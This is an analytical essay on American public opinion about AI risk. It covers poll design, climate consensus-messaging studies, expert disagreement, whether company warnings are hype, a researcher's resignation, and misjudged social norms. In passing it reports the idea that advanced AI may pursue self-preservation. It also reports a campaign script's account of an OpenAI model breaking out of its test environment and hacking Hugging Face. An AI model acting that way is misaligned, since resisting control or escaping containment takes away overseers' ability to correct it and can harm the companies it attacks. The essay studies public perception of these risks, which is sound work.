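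The Associated Press poll instead asked how important various goals were for the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten respondents rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times. But respondents could rate every goal as important, so the results don't show which of these two they would give up if they had to choose.

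When pollsters ask about trade-offs, they tend to name a downside that many respondents don't mind. The 86 per cent in the Quinnipiac University Poll supported safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but someone who thinks AI is moving too fast would see slower development as a benefit. Pollsters would learn more by naming something that respondents themselves might lose, such as a cheaper service or growth in their pension fund. Half of the respondents in the ABC poll said AI was good for them personally, so some of them might turn against a slowdown if they expected it to leave them worse off.

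### Opinions made up on the spot

Many people probably don't consider whether AI companies should face mandatory standards until a pollster asks them. In the Annenberg survey, 24 per cent had heard little or nothing about AI. A respondent with no view may form one from whatever comes to mind, including the wording of the question, rather than admit to having none. Rethink Priorities called such answers "pseudo-opinions" and worried that some of its own results might be examples.

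How a poll describes AI can make a large difference to people's answers. Early in 2023, only 9 per cent of respondents to a Monmouth University poll said AI would do more good than harm. A few months later, 48 per cent said so in a Rethink Priorities poll. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities also offered a finer range of answers, so fewer people chose the one saying that good and harm would be equal.

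Poll results also depend heavily on whether people are offered a middle answer. In the ABC poll, people had to say whether AI was good or bad for society, and 57 per cent called it bad. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years and let people answer that good and bad effects would be equal. Thirty-five per cent chose that answer, while 39 per cent expected a negative impact and 18 per cent a positive one. This makes the public look more divided and unsure than the ABC result does. The questions also differed in other ways, but much of the gap probably comes from people with no firm view who had to pick a side in the ABC poll.

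Annenberg also tested how firm opinions are by interviewing the same 1,241 people in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The share expecting a negative impact barely changed, from 42 to 39 per cent. Individual answers changed more. The correlation between a person's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly and 0 that it didn't help at all. The national figure can therefore stay stable even when many people change their answers, if they change them in opposite directions.

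People's views about AI's impact were about as steady as their reports of how often they had used AI in the past month, for which the correlation was 0.66. Answering that question doesn't require inventing an opinion, but some people's habits must have changed, and others may have described the same habit differently, as "a few times" in March and "many times" in July. Changes in people's answers about AI's impact therefore don't prove that their opinions are flimsy.

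### Worry when nobody asks

All of these polls measure prompted concern, which people express after a question has mentioned the danger. Unprompted concern is what they bring up themselves, for example when a pollster asks for the country's most important problem without offering a list. Rankings are a useful compromise because respondents see AI listed but have to weigh it against other issues. Extinction placed low in the ranking by Coleman and colleagues, though that covered extinction from any cause.

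Rethink Priorities designed its 2023 poll partly to find out how much the concern people express when asked about AI risk differs from their everyday worry. YouGov had found that 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. 72 per cent answered only a little or not at all, and fewer than one in ten worried a lot. When asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 42 per cent picked nuclear war and 4 per cent picked AI.

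Daily worry about AI may well be higher now, after three more years of news about it. But people may still use the word "concerned" to mean that an outcome is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it, as Rethink Priorities pointed out. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely and never worries about it can truthfully tell the Quinnipiac University Poll that she is very concerned, because extinction would be the worst thing that could happen. Dreksler and colleagues found that most survey questions about AI measure what people think, and they point out that feelings and behaviour don't necessarily follow from what people think.

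People also worry more about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 58 per cent expected AI to be bad for employment over the next ten years. In the spring, 29 per cent were worried about losing their own job or having their hours cut. Many respondents weren't working, but among those who were, about 41 per cent were worried.

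Answers to prompted questions are an especially unreliable guide to how people will vote. Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac pollsters they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails on AI, and WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) concluded that AI could play a major role in November's midterms. But a voter can say the same about many other policies, and still choose a candidate who opposes guardrails if she agrees with him on taxes.

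If 70 per cent of voters in a district want AI to slow down, their representative can be fairly confident that few want it to speed up, but she can't tell how many would change their vote over the issue. Suppose 25 per cent oppose a slowdown, and 2 per cent of supporters and 6 per cent of opponents would switch candidates on this issue alone. Supporting a slowdown would then win her 1.4 per cent of the vote (0.70 × 2) and lose her 1.5 per cent (0.25 × 6), even though supporters outnumber opponents by almost three to one.

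## Whose warnings about AI do people believe?

Few people can check for themselves whether an AI system might escape human control, so they have to decide whom to believe. It makes sense to believe someone who knows the subject and has no reason to mislead. But AI experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and many of the people warning about it work for companies that sell it. Climate change is a simpler case because nearly all climate scientists agree, and researchers have tested what happens when people find that out.

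### What changes when people learn that scientists agree?

At least 97 per cent of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change, but in 2014 only 12 per cent of Americans put the figure at 90 per cent or higher. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) argued that correcting people's estimates of this agreement would change their own views. According to their gateway belief model, people who learn how strongly scientists agree become more convinced that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and more worried about it. These changes in turn make them more likely to support public action.

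They tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Most participants saw a message about the consensus, such as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor, and a control group did not. Everyone answered the same questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Average answer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of climate scientists who agree | 67.0 | 79.7 | +12.7 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 73.1 | 77.0 | +3.9 |
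| Belief that humans cause it | 64.0 | 68.0 | +4.0 |
| Worry about it | 62.8 | 67.3 | +4.5 |
| Support for public action | 75.2 | 76.9 | +1.7 |

The effect shrinks along the way from hearing about the scientists to supporting action. By the model's own coefficients, a message that raises the estimate of agreement by 12.8 points raises belief that climate change is happening by about 1.54 points, belief that humans cause it by 1.92 and worry by 1.25. The effect on support is then

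0.08 × 1.54 + 0.08 × 1.92 + 0.19 × 1.25 ≈ 0.5,

or half a point out of 100. Much of the rise in the table may therefore have another cause, such as answering the same questions twice. The later steps in the model are also less secure than the first. The researchers chose at random who saw a message, but they couldn't choose at random who became worried, and worried people may support action for other reasons.

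The legal scholar Dan Kahan and others doubted that such messages would work outside an experiment. Campaigners had publicised the consensus for years, yet the public's understanding of it had hardly changed. People also tend to interpret evidence to suit their politics, so the messages might backfire among conservatives. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that past campaigns had reached too few people and had competed with growing misinformation. In their experiment, Republicans responded more than Democrats, though this may be because Republicans' initial estimates were lower and had more room to rise.

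Later research supports them on backfiring but confirms that the effects are small. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. It found that a single message raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and their own belief in the facts by 0.12. If half of the people who saw no message accepted a claim, a rise of 0.12 would mean that about 55 per cent of those who saw one did. Rode and colleagues (2022) pooled 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found an even smaller effect of 0.09 on attitudes to climate change, with little sign of a backlash.

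Messages about scientific consensus also seem to have little effect on support for policy. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), which had 10,527 participants, those who read such a message estimated scientific agreement more accurately and became very slightly more worried, but the message had no direct effect on their support for public action. Adding that 88 per cent of climate experts consider climate change a crisis made no further difference. About two-thirds of the participants had a university degree, so they were not typical of their countries' populations.

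### Is there a consensus about AI to report?

Campaigners would struggle to find an AI equivalent of the 97 per cent message. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A person can agree with that while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely. The experts fell into two camps, which saw AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final aims. Someone can evidently be an expert on AI without having studied the arguments about losing control of it.

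Experts also differ about which dangers matter most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 of them each chose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 per cent of the experts chose. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent.

Experts' probability estimates are also hard to turn into a simple message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Hearing "5 per cent" might alarm someone who had never considered the possibility but reassure someone who had just read a book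 about it.

Journalists can give a false impression of disagreement by quoting a sceptic for every scientist. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites research in which news reports that gave sceptics too much space lowered readers' estimates of agreement among climate scientists. But a reporter who quotes both Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun on AI risk is describing a real disagreement among experts.

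Few studies have tested the gateway model on AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which reading about a scientific consensus increased support for AI research indirectly, by improving people's opinions of AI and making them more hopeful. Those messages were about AI's benefits, and a message about its dangers might work differently because it would have to work through worry instead.

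The effect of a consensus message also depends on what people think of the scientists. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which used surveys of American adults from 2023 to 2025, found that people view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI science is having unintended consequences. This may not make AI scientists' warnings less credible, since a person who thinks they are careless may well trust their warnings more than their reassurances.

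### Why do some people reject the extinction statement?

The extinction statement of May 2023 was an attempt to show that many experts agree. Most Americans accepted it when pollsters read it to them, with 59 per cent agreeing in one poll and 70 per cent in another. Rethink Priorities asked a new sample for their reasons in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. About 31 per cent disagreed, and the researchers sorted their comments into one or more themes.

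| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and some might have accepted a more modest statement. People also often named climate change as a competing priority. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that something else mattered more (43 per cent against 28). Some published critics made the same objection. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that other risks from AI are as important as extinction and much more urgent.

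Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people concluded "we needn't worry about it now" directly from "AI can't do this today". They may have had other reasons they didn't write down, such as believing there will be time to respond later. One person recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and observed that 39 years had passed, which is similar to the complaint about false alarms.

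None of the themes concerns the people who signed the statement, so suspicion of the technology industry may have mattered less than the industry's critics suppose, at least in 2023. But the question was about the statement, which doesn't mention its signers, so people who distrusted them had little reason to say so. People are also poor judges of what influenced them, as the interviews after the smoke experiment suggested.

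### Can a campaigner change people's minds in an evening?

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

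Soares and Kestin polled the audience anonymously before and after the event. They asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went on largely unimpeded. The 89 people they could match across both polls gave an average of 50.5 per cent before the event and 56.9 per cent after it. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The table leaves out one attendee who had heard nothing about the subject before.

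| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their answers most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The climate messages also worked better on people who hadn't heard them before. But the 60 per cent is nine people out of 15. Participants chose from seven ranges rather than giving a number, and the middle ranges were 20 points wide, so nine people each moving up one range would be enough to produce the average change of 12 points. The experts' apparent shift in the other direction comes from two people.

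The audience was far from typical. Before the event, its median estimate was already around 50 per cent, and 93 per cent of the audience agreed with the extinction statement. Some people may have given a higher answer afterwards because they felt they were supposed to, though the poll's anonymity would have reduced that pressure. Another 40 people answered only the first poll, and if they were less impressed by the event, the average exaggerates its effect.

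The event also had no control group, and nobody polled the audience again a month later. Soares, the speaker, and Kestin, the moderator, wrote up the results themselves, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the exercise, although they are open about most of these problems. The event can't show whether people responded to the arguments, to Soares himself or to the other people in the room. Researchers could separate these influences by having an actor, an academic and an AI executive read the same talk to different audiences.

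### Are the companies' warnings a form of advertising?

Americans have little trust in the people who run AI companies. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 45 per cent said they had no trust in them at all, 29 per cent not much, 21 per cent some and 3 per cent a lot. When CBS News asked why companies encourage people to use AI, the answers ranged from making everyday tasks easier to replacing human workers altogether.

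Many people who distrust these leaders still worry about AI. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74 per cent distrusted the companies' leaders, so at least 47 per cent of Americans (73 + 74 − 100) did both. They may have distrusted the leaders' warnings and got their concern from somewhere else, or believed the warnings but distrusted the leaders to do anything about the danger. The pollsters asked about trust in general, so their figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

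Critics often say that AI companies' warnings are hype. One version of this objection is that a warning advertises the product, because a system that might end the world must be powerful enough to attract investors and business customers. Another is that companies warn of danger to get rules that suit them. For example, mandatory safety tests costing $10 million a year would barely affect a company with revenue of $10 billion, but would force a start-up with revenue of $10 million to close.

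Both versions describe real incentives, but a company that calls its product dangerous may also frighten customers and attract lawsuits and strict regulators. Even when a chief executive asks for a slowdown, his motives are hard to judge, because a limit on everyone would cost his company money but might also protect its lead over smaller rivals. The objection is weaker against the academics who signed the extinction statement, most of whom have no AI product to sell.

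A speaker's motive also doesn't settle whether the warning is true. Smoke alarm companies profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. At most, the hype objection shows that an executive's warning is poor evidence and that people should look for better evidence elsewhere.

How poor it is depends on how often someone would give the warning without believing it. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that an executive really fears AI. Suppose also that 60 per cent of executives who fear it would say so in public, and 40 per cent of those who don't would say the same for publicity. By Bayes' rule, hearing the warning raises the chance that he is sincere only from 50 to 60 per cent:

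0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%.

Now suppose that a researcher resigns over the danger and gives up a large sum of money, which 5 per cent of frightened researchers would do but only 0.5 per cent of the others. The chance that she is sincere becomes

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.005) ≈ 91%.

Economists call such an act a costly signal, because people who don't mean it are unlikely to make the sacrifice. Researchers who keep their jobs may still be worried. On the same figures, 95 per cent of the frightened researchers would stay, so a researcher who stays still has a 49 per cent chance of being frightened.

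### What does a resignation show?

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his to keep. He told her he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

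Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a signature on an open letter, but nobody has said how much money he gave up. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and a slowdown would probably make them less valuable, so he was also arguing against his own interest as a shareholder. His criticism of Anthropic could help OpenAI by hurting its main rival, but he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

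NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasts Jacob Coxon with earlier researchers who quit over safety, and reports that most of them had cashed out their shares first. Mills wrote only that their shares had presumably vested. The word "whistleblower" is also too strong, since Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared it would come under pressure to do so. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

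Coxon also answered the hype objection in his post, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ printed at length (*Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*). He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound sensible in the press, and express their fears in private. If so, the public warnings are milder than what these people think. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His reply supports the claim about what insiders believe, but it isn't independent evidence of the danger itself, since the two men worked at the same company and probably heard the same arguments.

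People often ask why anyone who believed warnings about AI would keep building it. Coxon answered that many people at OpenAI haven't fully taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understand them but expect nobody else to act responsibly, and conclude that they had better build advanced AI first. He considers this reasoning arrogant, but it is consistent, so continuing to work on AI doesn't prove that someone is unafraid of it.

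Giving up money shows that Coxon believes what he says, and his three years of training AI models at two leading companies suggest that he knows how fast they are improving. He could still be wrong about whether those models will escape control by 2030, and other people with similar experience doubt that they will.

It is also unclear how much the resignation changed public opinion. The post had more than 115 million views on X within about a day, but a view only means that the post appeared on a screen. The polls later that month also followed other AI news, including Amodei's essay, so they can't isolate Coxon's effect.

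### Do people follow their party?

A party cue is a social cue that shows where a party or its leaders stand. Its influence can be informational, if a voter thinks the president knows more than she does about China, or normative, if she doesn't want to sound like the other side. President Trump has opposed slowing down AI development because he thinks it would give China an advantage. If Republicans took their views from him, they should be less worried than Democrats about the pace of AI.

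They are, but the size of the gap between the parties depends on the question.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public interest should come first | 83% | 77% | 6 |
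| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Associated Press and NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The parties may seem to have agreed in 2025 and then moved apart only because the table's questions measure different things. A person can dislike AI in daily life without wanting the government to regulate it, and Republicans are often wary of regulation in general. The question about whether the government has done too little also gives Democrats a chance to criticise a Republican administration. Nearly everyone says that the public interest matters, so the parties can't differ much on that. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) does give some evidence of a real shift, reporting that Republicans had been the more concerned party in Pew's earlier surveys.

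Annenberg's question is the only one in the table that was asked more than once, and the results show no sign that Republicans were turning against regulation. The share of Republicans who favored it rose 5 points between the winter and the summer, roughly what chance alone could produce in groups of about 500 people. Both rounds ended before the September argument about slowing down, so they can't show how Republicans reacted to it. The Associated Press and NORC poll came afterwards, but it has no earlier figure for comparison. It shows only that more than half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast even though their president opposed a slowdown.

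Party loyalty matters much more when pollsters name politicians. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said that Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. Annenberg describes AI as less polarised in comparison with issues such as immigration. The 65-point gap on AI was the smallest of the eight issues in the survey, while the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

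Cues from party leaders may be weak on AI because many people trust neither party on the issue. According to the Los Angeles Times, about four in ten Americans trust neither, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats think their own party is better on it. But Democrats and Republicans already disagree about international cooperation. Fox News found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. This disagreement matters for a pause in AI development because most proposals for one depend on an international agreement.

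A pollster could measure the effect of a party cue by telling half of the respondents what Trump thinks about a slowdown before asking everyone for their own view. Campaigners have tried something similar with company leaders, though less rigorously. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to separate groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced the three men's warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, and both groups found the danger much more plausible.

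This is campaign research rather than a controlled experiment. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, for example by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. The three executives may not have been the main problem in the first round. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group.

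## Do people know how worried others are?

Someone who hears a warning about AI may want to know what other people think of it before deciding how seriously to take it. She can't look at everyone's faces in a country of more than 300 million people, as she could in a smoke-filled room, so she has to guess based on her friends, the news and whoever speaks up most. Researchers have studied these guesses, called second-order beliefs, most thoroughly for climate change, and have found that most people greatly underestimate how many others want something done.

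### How badly do people misjudge opinion on climate change?

In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults what percentage of the country was worried about climate change and what percentage supported each of four climate policies. They compared the average guesses with national polls from the same year that described the policies in the same words.

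| Opinion | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Supports a carbon tax | 67% | 37% |
| Supports wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Supports 100 per cent renewable electricity | 66% | 40% |
| Supports a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

On each question, between 79 and 88 per cent of participants guessed too low. Supporters of these policies outnumbered opponents by about two to one, but the average participant thought supporters were a minority. Democrats, Republicans and independents all made this mistake, and people judged opinion in their own state no more accurately than national opinion.

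Uncertainty alone can't explain the error. People who have no idea tend to guess about 50 per cent, which would put the average guess for the carbon tax between 50 and 67. Many participants did answer about 50, but another large group answered about 25.

The polls may have exaggerated support, since some people agree with whatever a pollster reads out. Sparkman and colleagues reply that a flattering description of a policy should raise people's guesses about others' support as much as it raises support itself. That is true only if participants can tell how much the wording sways other people, which is doubtful. But the polls would have to overstate support for a carbon tax by 30 points to explain the whole gap between measured and guessed support.

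The same objection is more serious for the largest survey of this kind, in which Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) questioned nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of people worldwide said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, while the average guess at that share was 43 per cent. People can say this to an interviewer without having to pay. If a third of those who said they would give the money would not do so, the true figure would be 46 per cent and the average guess would be nearly right.

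People who follow politics for a living make similar mistakes. In *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, Mildenberger and Tingley (2017) used six surveys to study the public in the United States and China, as well as American political and intellectual elites. Every group tended to underestimate how many people accepted climate science and supported climate policies, and members of every group overestimated how similar others' views were to their own. Sparkman and colleagues cite other research in which many congressional staff underestimated support for limits on carbon pollution in their own districts. Politicians who want to be re-elected are unlikely to back a reform if their staff wrongly think voters dislike it.

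### Why do people guess too low?

People partly project their own views onto others. Republicans, who are less likely to support the climate policies, guessed that public support was 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats did. Powdthavee and Geiger likewise found that people's own willingness to pay was the best predictor of a country's average guess about others' willingness.

But projection can't explain why the average is too low. Suppose 66 per cent of people support a policy, supporters guess that 60 per cent do, and opponents guess 40. The average guess is then

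0.66 × 60 + 0.34 × 40 = 53.2%.

When most people support something, projection (assuming that others share one's views) should lead to an average guess of support above half. Even Democrats guessed below half, so something else must lower everyone's estimates.

News coverage may be one reason people misjudge how worried others are. American journalists used to give people who deny climate change far more time than their numbers justified. Sparkman and colleagues found larger errors among people who consumed conservative news and people who lived in more conservative states, even after allowing for their own politics. These are only correlations, and people choose their news, so the coverage may not have caused the errors. A loud minority could have the same effect without news coverage, because someone who hears ten confident sceptics at work may not notice the thirty colleagues who said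 nothing.

People's impressions may also be out of date. Public opinion can change years before the law does, and until the law changes, people see little sign that others have changed their minds.

### What happens when people keep quiet or pretend?

The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence" in 1974, in which people who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes their view seem rarer still, so more people keep quiet.

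Suppose 60 of 100 villagers are worried about a chemical plant and the other 40 are not. The 40 always say what they think, but at first only half of the worried villagers do. That makes 30 worried speakers and 40 calm ones, so the worried seem to make up 43 per cent of the village. Suppose also that the share of worried villagers who speak each time equals the share of the village that seemed worried the time before. About 26 of them speak the second time, and the worried seem to make up 39 per cent. The number eventually settles at 20, when the worried seem to be a third of the village, although 60 per cent are still worried and nobody has lied.

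Some people lie about their views because of social pressure, as when students who dislike heavy drinking claim to enjoy it. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. If 10 of the silent villagers now falsely say they aren't worried, the village hears from 20 people who say they are worried and 50 who say they aren't, so the worried seem to make up only 29 per cent. Kuran used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including people who had privately wanted them.

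Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, put silence and pretence into one mathematical model. Each person can speak for a new norm (x = 1), speak for the old one (x = −1) or say nothing (x = 0), and picks whichever has the highest value of

u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂zx.

Here y is the person's attitude, from −1 to 1, and z is her estimate of the average attitude. The benefit of the new norm is b, and c is what she loses by speaking. k₁ is how much she cares about being true to herself, and k₂ is how much she cares about fitting in. Silence always has a value of 0.

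Suppose b = 0, c = 0.2 and k₁ = k₂ = 0.5. A woman who favours the new norm (y = 0.6) but thinks others oppose it (z = −0.4) gets −0.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.1 from speaking for it, so she keeps quiet. If she learns that opinion is evenly divided (z = 0), the value rises to 0.1 and she speaks. A man who mildly favours the new norm (y = 0.2) but thinks almost everyone opposes it (z = −0.8) gets −0.2 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.1 from speaking against it, so he speaks against a norm he favours.

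The model's most interesting result is that people can misjudge one another even when they all speak honestly. Their attitudes change first, and their beliefs about everyone else catch up later. As a simplified example, suppose the share of people worried about something jumps from 40 to 65 per cent, and each year people's guesses close a fifth of the remaining gap. After two years the average guess is

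65 − 25 × 0.8² = 49%,

so the average person still thinks the worried are a minority.

In the model, the guesses eventually catch up. In loose cultures, which tolerate unusual behaviour, the gap grows large and then closes quickly. In tight cultures, which punish people for breaking strict rules, the gap is smaller but lasts longer. Researchers who run a single survey could therefore find a big gap or none, depending on when they run it.

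The model can't predict how long a gap will last in practice. Gavrilets and colleagues estimate that 500 of its steps could represent two or three months for something people do every day, such as recycling, or several decades for a subject they rarely encounter. The model also leaves out slanted news coverage and unrepresentative circles of friends, so it can't show that the time lag matters more than those factors.

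### Does correcting the mistake change what people do?

If people keep quiet only because they misjudge how worried others are, the remedy is to tell them the truth. In an experiment by Mildenberger and Tingley, people supported climate policies more after they corrected their beliefs about others. Mildenberger and Tingley also cite a 2016 study by Geiger and Swim, in which people who underestimated others' concern were less willing to discuss climate change, and became more willing when they learned the true figures.

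Later results have been less encouraging. Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2025) told people in 11 countries how many others in their country believe that humans are causing climate change. This made participants slightly more willing to express their own opinion, but had almost no effect on their willingness to do anything else. Powdthavee and Geiger describe the evidence on corrections as mixed, and note that they tend to work best where people's estimates are furthest from the truth.

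In an experiment in Saudi Arabia, telling people what others thought changed their behaviour. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed about 500 young married men in Riyadh. The vast majority privately thought women should be able to work outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men agreed. Of the men who were then told the true figure, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Months later, the wives of the men who were told were also more likely to have had a job interview.

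These husbands had probably held back in large part because they feared other men's disapproval, and they had an obvious next step. Someone deciding whether to fly less has other reasons to hesitate, such as missing a holiday. A correction can remove only the reluctance that comes from misjudging other people, so it should affect what people are willing to say more than what they are willing to give up. It might even reduce effort if people who learn that most others are worried leave the problem to them.

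Experiments also make corrections look easier than they are. The political scientist James Druckman, who studies what American partisans believe about each other, points out that outside the laboratory, people also encounter contrary information and others who question whether the correction is true. A reader who learns that most Americans want stricter rules for AI may see a dozen posts claiming the opposite that evening.

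### Is there a similar gap about AI?

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks members of the public both how worried they are about AI and how worried they think other people are. Pollsters could easily do this by adding a question to their existing polls.

It is unclear whether people underestimate or overestimate how worried others are about AI. The climate research suggests that they would underestimate it, especially while the president opposes a slowdown. But warnings of extinction get a lot of coverage, and someone who keeps seeing them may think other people are more frightened than they are. People could also make both mistakes at once, overestimating others' fear of extinction and underestimating their support for safety standards.

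Some surveys that look relevant don't measure how worried people think others are. For example, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 how risky AI was. About 49 per cent said it was very or extremely risky for society, and 35 per cent said it was that risky for the average American. The second figure measures how much danger respondents think the average American is in.

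The closest match to this question is a survey of 327 researchers who work on language and AI, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). The researchers said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then estimated what share of their colleagues would agree. A substantial minority agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

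The researchers surveyed by Michael and colleagues were often wrong about one another's views. They greatly overestimated, for example, how many colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field. The errors singled out in the summary don't concern catastrophe, but they show that specialists who attend the same conferences can misjudge opinion in their own profession. The survey predates ChatGPT and reached only about 5 per cent of the researchers it was aimed at, so it is a poor guide to what researchers believe about one another now.

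A later survey asked AI researchers why other people are worried, not how many are. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 55 per cent of 671 respondents thought people's concerns about future risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research to a large extent or almost entirely. A researcher who believes this has little reason to treat public worry as evidence of danger, even if she knows how common it is.

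Some AI executives seem to have misjudged the public. According to Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*, executives at several leading laboratories told Axios that they were surprised by how negative opinion was. The head of an email company said his firm didn't "really see" the negative polling. These are a few remarks to reporters, and executives have a reason to play down hostility to their products. But the remarks would fit the climate findings, in which people projected their own views onto others and elites were no better than anyone else at judging public opinion.

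### Can social media show what people think?

Online posts are a poor guide to what people think about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) uses surveys instead because people who argue online are far from representative. Posts are especially unhelpful for detecting a spiral of silence, because researchers who collect them miss the opinions that people hesitated to post (*Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, 2025). That paper's solution is to have a language model suggest controversial topics for an online community, and then ask active members about them.

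80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, claims in its newsletter that "bot farms" are flooding X with posts meant to create the false impression that most people want faster AI development and no regulation. The writer says he sees such posts every day but doesn't know who is paying for them. He offers no other evidence, and the claim remains unverified.

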